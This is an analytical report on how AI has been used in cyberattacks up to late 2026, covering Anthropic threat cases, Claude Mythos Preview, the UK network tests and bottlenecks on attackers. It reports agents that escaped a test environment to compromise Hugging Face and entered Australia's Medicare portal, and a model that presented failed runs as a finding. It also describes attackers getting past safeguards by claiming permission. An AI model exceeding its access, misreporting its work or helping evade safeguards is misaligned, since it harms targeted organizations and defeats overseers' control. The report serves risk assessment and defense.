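AI also seems to let one person attack more organizations. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist got into the internal systems of at least 14. The Chinese state group had broken into only a handful of about 30 targets the year before. A party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the activist was more capable.

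Much of the scale of these attacks comes from targeting suppliers. A suspected ShinyHunters member broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Sandworm used the same approach long before AI agents existed, when it spread NotPetya through accounting software. AI made it easier to understand an unfamiliar supplier's systems and to sort the stolen data.

Attackers no longer have to build their own agent systems. Since at least August 2026, they have used ARTEX, a free AI tool for security testing, against organizations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Markovic reports that the FBI warned about it on November 13. Attackers adopted ARTEX about as fast as Horowitz's theory would predict for a tool that costs little and requires hardly any reorganization.

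Stolen API keys have reduced the price further. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected Chinese group is also thought to have run AI models inside networks it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts.

Developers' safeguards did little to stop the attackers whose logs Talos collected. Biasini found that users often got past the safeguards just by claiming to have permission. One attacker whose model refused a task completed it with an uncensored model. The logs come from attackers who kept using AI, so they probably underrepresent people who gave up after a refusal.

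### Whether skill still matters

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". But a month earlier, Biasini of Talos had found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Beginners made malicious programs that worked but did little, and struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers got complex and impressive results.

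Guru and colleagues provide some support for Anthropic's position. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of their risk score, which means the two share about 8% of their variation (0.28²). But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, whereas Talos looked at how good the results were. Both findings could be true if beginners now attempt the same things as experts but do them less well.

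Anthropic's detailed cases involve few beginners. The suspected ShinyHunters members belonged to an established criminal scene, GTG-50020 had broken into companies before, and the Russian group was probably a state service. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The French-speaking activist is the best example of one person doing far more than we would once have expected, but even this activist wrote a custom scanning tool and knew enough to direct several agents.

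The record therefore supports the view that AI greatly increases what people with some skill can do. It contains much less evidence of people with no skill carrying out serious attacks. This may partly be because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would rarely include a beginner's clumsy attack on a small business.

Most break-ins still start the way they did before attackers had better tools. Anthropic's cases relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, likewise emphasizes the human and organizational failures that let intruders in. Fixing these failures protects an organization whether or not attackers use AI.

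### Evidence on losses

A count of incidents doesn't measure how much victims lost, because a failed fraud and a theft from 200 companies are each one entry in the database. To work out AI's contribution, we would also have to know what the same attackers would have stolen without it.

Some of the largest losses with a known amount come from deception. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. *AI Hacking Incidents* rates AI use in this case as confirmed. It also lists a Hong Kong romance-fraud ring that police linked to about $46 million in losses, but rates AI's role there as only suspected. Both cases date from 2024, a year for which the database lists no attacks in which AI carried out the attack itself. The growth in autonomous attacks since then therefore does not measure growth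 in losses.

Most of the sums published for break-ins are what attackers hoped to get. GTG-50020 sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, through either ransom or sale, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid. One suspected ShinyHunters member claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims while also extorting them.

The amount of stolen data is better documented. According to Anthropic, suspected ShinyHunters members took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then built a website where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. The website could endanger those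 supporters without costing any company much money.

SiliconANGLE describes a health-care company that lost drug research and its own AI model to extortionists. The loss was serious, but it isn't evidence that the criminals used AI to carry out the theft.

Sabotage is rare in this record. Techniques for disrupting or destroying systems made up 2.8% of the activity that Guru and colleagues classified. Suspected ShinyHunters members who broke into an energy company claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't say that they actually controlled any. Most of the cases are thefts, and none is comparable to the Ukrainian blackouts or the attack on Kyivstar.

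Greater autonomy also didn't reliably mean greater harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic investigated, a person directed every step. Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly lowers the attacker's costs and leaves the possible payoff about the same. For example, an attack on a small firm that brings in $5,000 on average isn't worthwhile if it takes $8,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes $4,000 in profit on average, and thousands of small firms become worth attacking.

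In that case, the average loss per attack could fall while total losses rose. Many of the new victims would be small organizations that don't hire Mandiant and rarely appear in the news, so the damage could grow for some time before published reports showed it.

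## Claude Mythos Preview, the UK network tests and intrusions by AI agents

None of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its most capable models. Anthropic began restricting them in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Tests of that model and of later OpenAI models are the best evidence of how well AI can attack a network by itself. Also in 2026, AI developers' own agents broke into real organizations that nobody had told them to attack.

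### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview, without human help, found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote the exploits needed to attack through them. The model also combined several flaws into longer attacks.

The measured improvement depended on the test. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to crash a program using a flaw described to it, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports. Crashing a program is often only the first step toward controlling it, so a model can do well on CyberGym and still be of little use to an attacker. A test closer to what an attacker needs asked for working exploits against the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice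 in several hundred attempts, according to mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*.

Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about the later steps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploit primitives and join them into a complete attack. An exploit primitive is a small forbidden ability, such as reading memory that a program should keep private, and an attacker usually needs several. The model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving it only to selected organizations.

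At first, outsiders could only partly test Anthropic's strongest claims, because the company kept many of the flaws secret while software makers fixed them. The consultancy SingerLewak noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) that this was still the case in late April.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on the same day as Mythos Preview. The project gave defenders access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

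By May 22, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify the flaws, report them to the software's makers and fix them, rather than by how fast they could find them. In June it invited about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later divided the program into three levels of access for which security teams can apply.

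The count of 10,000 covers flaws the partners found, and finding a flaw does not by itself make computers safer. Someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and every organization that uses the software then has to install it. Until they do, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it.

### Epoch AI's review

Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions.

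For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some testers had found the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

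At 21 large organizations, the number of recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the project. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

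Partners' accounts differ too. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools.

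The curl result is hard to interpret because people and other AI tools had already searched that code thoroughly. The new model may have been no better than the old tools, or there may have been almost nothing left to find. Running old and new models on the same unexamined code with the same budget would distinguish these explanations, but no public test had done this.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered, both of which save human time. The jump in exploits is more important for estimating misuse, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works rather than the complete list a defender wants.

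### The UK tests from April to December

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these models on whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

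Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

| Test network | Model | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
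| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect small differences between models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have led by this much about 18% of the time by chance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

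AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

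*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the test. The network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate sections for office work, administration and research. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no valid account, and had to gain administrator control of the research section without being told how. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

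GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All 12 runs were against the same network, Zero Energy, so the larger uncertainty is how many other networks the model could beat.

### From the test network to a real attack

AISI switched off the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. The result therefore applies directly to someone who steals a model or has permission to use it without safeguards. Anyone else must first get past refusals and monitoring. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But attackers have often got past other models' safeguards simply by claiming to have permission, so it is uncertain how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

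Zero Energy ran software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on each computer, but no person or AI was there to investigate and respond, so a model could make noisy mistakes for hours without anyone acting on them. In a company with a security team, GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours would give the defenders a long time to notice. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion suggests that they often would notice.

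But not every company has such a team, and some teams miss intruders. In 2026, testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke deeply into two critical infrastructure organizations, and only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organizations are far too few to estimate how common this is, but Zero Energy's lack of defenders makes it different from some real targets, not all of them.

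The setup error was a misconfigured router that let the models appear to be inside the network and reach its protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside, but weak evidence that they can get in. Many real intruders also skip the first stage by using a stolen password. AISI could find out how much the error mattered by fixing the router and repeating the runs.

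Zorz also notes that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onward. Both made the attack easier, though organizations that are slow to install updates share the second weakness. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. This could have made the attack easier or harder than one on a large company, which has more mistakes to exploit but takes an intruder longer to understand.

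Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models worked alone, and AISI noted that human guidance, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Even a perfect simulation would have ended when the model gained control of the research section, before an attacker had found anything there to sell, encrypt or use.

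### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber risk, and AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

Zero Energy is evidence of one of the two abilities that can earn the rating, carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, because the models had only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. The network was arguably not fully hardened, since it had a misconfigured router and a disabled protection. But those errors alone did not make the attack easy, because the older model had the same advantages on the same network and failed.

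The public evidence is more mixed for the other ability, exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

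The rating is reasonable because either ability is enough, and rating such a model as safer than it is could do far more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

### Intrusions by developers' own agents

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

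The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. According to Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), OpenAI had tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark meant to measure the limits of their hacking ability. The law firm Sparke Helmore describes how an agent escaped from its closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The intrusion lasted for days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

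GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The prototype may have done the hard part of the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the case is still a reason not to treat a failed test as proof that a model is harmless. A real organization can be easier to break into than a network that specialists spent months securing.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on health research, a task unrelated to hacking, when it entered the Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026. The portal belongs to Australia's public health insurance system (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

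The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), though three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Albanese also objected that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Emails and text messages published in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show delays within the government as well.

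In both cases, software gained access and carried out an intrusion without an attacker choosing the victim or directing the work. The same steps took Sandworm's operators months in Ukraine. The agents did have an organization's support, since OpenAI supplied the models, computing and tasks, but OpenAI had not organized an attack.

The harm probably stayed limited because nobody wanted to exploit the access. An agent trying to finish a benchmark or research task has no reason to demand a ransom, sell records or keep a system offline. The Medicare agent had also entered a statistics portal, where the files were less sensitive than patient records. The intrusion at Hugging Face was contained, though not quickly.

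Luck may also have played a part. An agent that had needed to change or delete something to complete its task might have done real damage, and OpenAI might not have stopped it in time. A criminal using similar agents would also have had a motive to do harm, which was missing in these cases. The cases are reassuring about accidents of this kind, but not about deliberate attacks with the same models.

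They also suggest that other intrusions have gone unreported. A developer that takes days to notice its own agent's intrusion can't be sure it has found every case, and a victim may not notice an agent that reads files and leaves.

### Explaining the absence of larger harm

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, after the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, there was still no comparable rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

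On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and they relied on ready-made agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. They were using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, and the feared surge of new exploits had not arrived.

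The simplest explanation, that the models can't do in reality what they do in tests, is now hard to defend for break-ins. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and developers' agents entered real organizations without trying to attack them. No public test has shown that AI agents can evade an alert security team or keep a utility offline for days, so a lack of capability could still explain why we haven't seen them do either.

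Restricted access explains some of the gap, since most attackers have never been able to use Mythos Preview, though there were reports in April that somebody had gained unauthorized access through a supplier. Restricted access can't explain why GPT-5.5 caused no disaster, because OpenAI released that model. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones as often as the early version of Mythos Preview did. OpenAI's safeguards may have helped, or attackers may have had easier ways to make money than trying a new kind of attack.

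Patching protects an organization even from an attacker who has the best model, but only against the flaws it fixes. It can also help attackers who move quickly, because an update reveals which flaw it repairs. The exploit_agent system that Google discovered was built to exploit this weakness.

Restricted access and patching could each explain why the NCSC saw attackers relying on old weaknesses. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could track the flaws that Glasswing's partners found but software makers were slow to fix. If restricted access protects the affected systems, attacks on them should jump once a model as good as Mythos Preview becomes freely available. If patching provides most of the protection, organizations that install updates quickly should suffer far fewer break-ins than similar organizations that don't, and that difference should change little after the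 model's release.

If neither the slow nor the fast organizations see more serious attacks after such a release, something other than a technical barrier probably held attackers back. They may lack people to handle more victims, or ways to profit from more access. If an open model matches Mythos Preview on tests but skilled attackers using it still fail against real networks, that would instead point to a lack of capability.

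In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. If an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview takes six to ten months from April 2026, it will arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautioned that the earlier gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump, so it could take longer.

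Researchers will need to record attack rates before and after a powerful open model is released. They will also have to allow for late disclosure, since the public learned of the Medicare breach three months after it happened and of the blackout Russia caused in Ukraine in October 2022 after 13 months. Few reported attacks in the first month or two after release would therefore be weak evidence that the model had done no harm.

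## Which bottlenecks recur and which of them AI could remove

A bottleneck is the step or resource that limits what an attacker achieves even when other steps become easier. The table compares the main cases.

| Actor | Capability shown | Effect achieved | What limited or enabled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandworm, 2015 and 2016 | Remote control of Ukrainian substations | Power cuts of up to six hours | Months of study made them possible; engineers restored power by hand |
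| Sandworm, 2017 (NotPetya) | A wiper that spread by itself | About $10 billion in damage, probably most of it outside Ukraine | A trusted software supplier delivered it; Sandworm gave up control |
| WannaCry's makers, 2017 | Ransomware that spread with a leaked exploit | Over 200,000 infected computers, but only about $140,000 in ransom | Many computers lacked an available patch; a researcher halted most of the spread |
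| Russian hackers, 2022 | Destructive attacks on about 50 organizations by June | Little visible help to the army | Too few hackers for the war, lost access, strong defenses |
| Sandworm, 2023 (Kyivstar) | Months of hidden access to a mobile operator | About a week of disruption at a company with 24 million subscribers | All customers depended on the same core systems |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological program | Money, equipment and scientists | No known victims | The wrong skills; leaders who ignored failed tests |
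| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical program | A capable chemist who could make sarin | About 20 deaths | Less need for practical skill; materials on the open market |
| Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial | Use of the leading AI models | No clear gain in completed core tasks over the internet alone | Wrong advice from the models and poor technique |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | AI agents that did most of the hacking | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | People had to check the agents' claims |
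| Credential thief, 2026 | A team of AI agents built in under six hours | Thousands of stolen passwords and keys | Any victim would do, and agents could test each password |
| OpenAI's own agents, 2026 | Break-ins that no attacker directed | Little known harm | Nobody wanted to exploit the access |

Differences in technical skill explain few of these outcomes. Sandworm showed great skill in attacking both the power grid and Kyivstar, but engineers could run the grid by hand and had no such option for Kyivstar's network. The cases are not a random sample, because failed attacks often stay secret. They can suggest which bottlenecks recur, but not how often each one stops an attack.

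### Skilled people

Aum and Russia were both short of people with the right skills. Aum had plenty of money but put a virologist in charge of growing bacteria, and Russia had too few hackers for such a large war. In hacking, the most direct substitute for skilled people is an agent that can run a whole operation. The Zero Energy test is the best evidence that such agents exist. Criminals have also handed over much of their work to agents, as suspected ShinyHunters members did when they collected login tokens.

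Ordinary workers are making the same substitution. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% of whom said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. A criminal who replaces an accomplice with AI also avoids having to share the money and the risk that the accomplice will testify in court. However, using a commercial model leaves records that its developer can read.

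The attacker still has to tell good work from bad. Talos found that beginners using AI made malware that worked but did little, and then struggled to improve it. This limit may weaken as agents get stuck less often and need less help from the user.

In biology, the nearest substitute is step-by-step troubleshooting, in which a model suggests a fix and the user tries it and reports what happened. The evidence for it is much weaker. The beginners in the 2025 trial often received wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, but more than half of those with a workable approach to the DNA task still failed. Not every new model brings a large improvement, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable in biology, but that the changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct jump.

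### Knowledge of the target

Sandworm spent months learning how three power companies worked before it could switch off their substations. AI agents can do much of this study by mapping a network, reading its documents and testing how its software responds. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a network it had never seen, in a median of 15.4 hours.

Some important facts about a target are not on its network. An AI agent inside a utility's computers might never learn that engineers can close the breakers by hand, or that the company keeps backups in another building. Defenders can also notice the activity needed to study a network. AI therefore seems more likely to help an attacker get control faster than to help them predict how much damage that control will do.

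An attacker can also avoid the problem by not caring who the victim is. NotPetya, WannaCry and the 2026 credential theft all required little knowledge of any particular organization.

### Replacing tools and access

Russia's 2022 cyber campaign weakened over time partly because it ran short of new malware and network access. AI can now supply some of the tools. For example, a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to keep rewriting its malware.

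The cost of a new exploit has also fallen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attacked six versions of Firefox. The model studied fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired and built working exploits for about $1,000 each. A small gang could afford that, and the model's developer couldn't cut off the gang's access.

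The test shows that an attacker doesn't need a restricted model to exploit the delay between a fix's release and its installation. It doesn't establish that open-weight models have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, because a fix points to the flaw, and finding an unknown flaw is harder.

An attacker with an exploit still has to reach a computer that lacks the fix, and after a destructive attack the victim's staff will be looking for intruders. AI reduces the effort of trying again, which helps most when there are many other possible victims and less when the target is one government ministry that has just rebuilt its network.

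### Coordination and judgment

An attacker can run many copies of an agent at once, which no group of human hackers can match. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Trammell was writing about AI research, but the same problem applies to attacks.

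Stealing passwords from a thousand companies is easy to divide among copies of an AI, because a failure at one company doesn't affect the others. Causing a regional blackout is harder to divide, because the attackers have to enter several companies, stay hidden in all of them and act at the same moment. Extra copies should therefore increase the number of easy victims more than the chance of success against a hard one. GTG-50020, for example, could attack dozens of AI companies in days but never got the one model it wanted.

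Human supervision also limits the number of attacks. If a person has to spend a share h of an operation's running time reviewing the agents' work, then

largest number of operations one person can supervise = 1 / h

In Anthropic's examples from the 2025 Chinese campaign, the human share of the work, h, was between 1% and 14%, so one person could supervise between seven and 100 operations at once. The real limit would be lower because these examples leave out the time spent choosing victims and using the stolen data. If agents needed no review, supervision would no longer be a bottleneck, so reducing the last few percent of human work can matter more than automating the first half.

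How much supervision AI can take over depends on its judgment, which most benchmarks measure poorly. Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding than at open-ended tasks.

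A score of 65% can overstate a model's usefulness. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test, even where much of it was good.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

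These results are good evidence that AI judgment is still unreliable, but they don't show that this will hold attackers back for long. The previous version of Fable had scored 65% only weeks earlier, so AI judgment may be improving quickly if the two rounds were comparable. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Attackers also don't need work that a research institute would publish, since a clumsy phishing message succeeds if one employee believes it.

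AI's scientific judgment is also weak but improving quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 computational biology problems with messy data, each estimated to take an expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most 31.5% of them in June, whereas GPT-5 had scored below 5% when OpenAI began building the original, easier version of the test. One expert reviewer thought most of the agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about faulty data. An attacker who trusts an overconfident agent could, like Aum, use a product that doesn't work.

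### Materials and physical work

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and somebody to do the work by hand. Automated laboratories could take over some of the manual work, and AI models can already direct them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a harmless protein without living cells. The robots ran each batch of experiments, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next one.

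The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the protein's cost by 40% compared with the best earlier method. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 had already devised changes that made a DNA-copying procedure 79 times as efficient. So models can improve real laboratory procedures as well as answer questions about them.

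But the Ginkgo project had conditions that Aum lacked. Experienced staff handled the chemicals and improved the procedures, and software rejected any experiment that the robots couldn't physically perform. The result covers one protein and one production system, and it is evidence of what AI adds to an excellent laboratory rather than a poor one.

A broader test of AI-run laboratories gave less impressive results. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories. The models chose mixtures of harmless solutions, for example to match a target color, and usually had 12 rounds per task. The laboratories ran 4,079 experiments in total.

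With four ingredients, three of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, and 15 runs did so in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for finding good mixtures in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. A human chemist might also have missed many of the targets, but the gap between simulation and reality is a reason not to rely on simulated laboratories to measure risk.

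The researchers also introduced hidden errors in how the equipment measured out liquid. The models recovered in 12 of these 20 runs. Gemini, which had been the best at finding mixtures, recovered in none of its three runs. In one run, Claude noticed that the system had changed but kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Local problems of this kind slowed experienced Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk, although the models' experiments were far simpler.

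A person could do the manual work while AI interprets the results, which requires less equipment. OpenAI tested how well AI interprets results with BioBasicsBench, which it built with the biotechnology company Ligo from real experiments. In its 100 tasks, agents interpret images of bacterial colonies, instrument readings and other raw data. According to DeepTech, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. In another, it identified the right patterns but matched them to the wrong samples and chose the wrong colony.

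An error of 12% may not matter, but choosing the wrong colony could ruin everything that follows. OpenAI warns that higher scores don't mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. Still, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and seeing that a culture looks wrong was one of the strongest examples of knowledge a text-based model couldn't supply.

AI helps least with access to materials. A group short of skilled people can buy its own robots, but then it needs more money. If it rents a commercial laboratory instead, the laboratory's staff can see its orders and refuse them. Companies that make DNA also screen orders for dangerous sequences, but screening is useful only if attackers can't get around it.

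SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade such screening. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, but an early version rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off its separate safety filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The materials bottleneck therefore depends partly on software safeguards and will be weaker where a capable model has none.

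### Turning access into gain

WannaCry's makers earned less than a dollar for each computer they infected. Other attackers have stolen large databases without any sign that they sold them. AI can sort stolen files by value, as Claude did in the 2025 Chinese campaign, and it can write ransom demands and translate negotiations.

This makes a large amount of stolen data easier to use but doesn't create a buyer for it. A victim with good backups can still refuse to pay, and the criminal still has to launder any money. How useful stolen documents are to a government depends on whether its leaders believe them, and Russia's leaders apparently did not before the 2022 invasion. The strongest current evidence is about speed, and there is little evidence that AI has increased the average amount an attacker earns from a break-in.

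Attackers who want only to destroy data or kill people don't face this bottleneck, because they don't need a buyer. The French-speaking activist who published a searchable database of people's political opinions didn't need one either.

### Defenders' response

Defenders ended several attacks by detecting malware, restoring computers or bypassing them. AI could help attackers keep attacks going by producing malware that spreads and adapts by itself. Unlike NotPetya and WannaCry, a worm with an AI model could inspect each machine, choose a way in and rewrite itself when a security product blocked it.

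Parts of such a worm already exist. Russian malware has queried an online model for commands, and Google has found an agent that turned newly published fixes into attacks without waiting for a person. No known attack has combined these abilities in software that spread widely through victims' networks. The worm would also need computing power for its model. An online service can cut off its access, and a victim might notice the resources used by a large model running on their computer.

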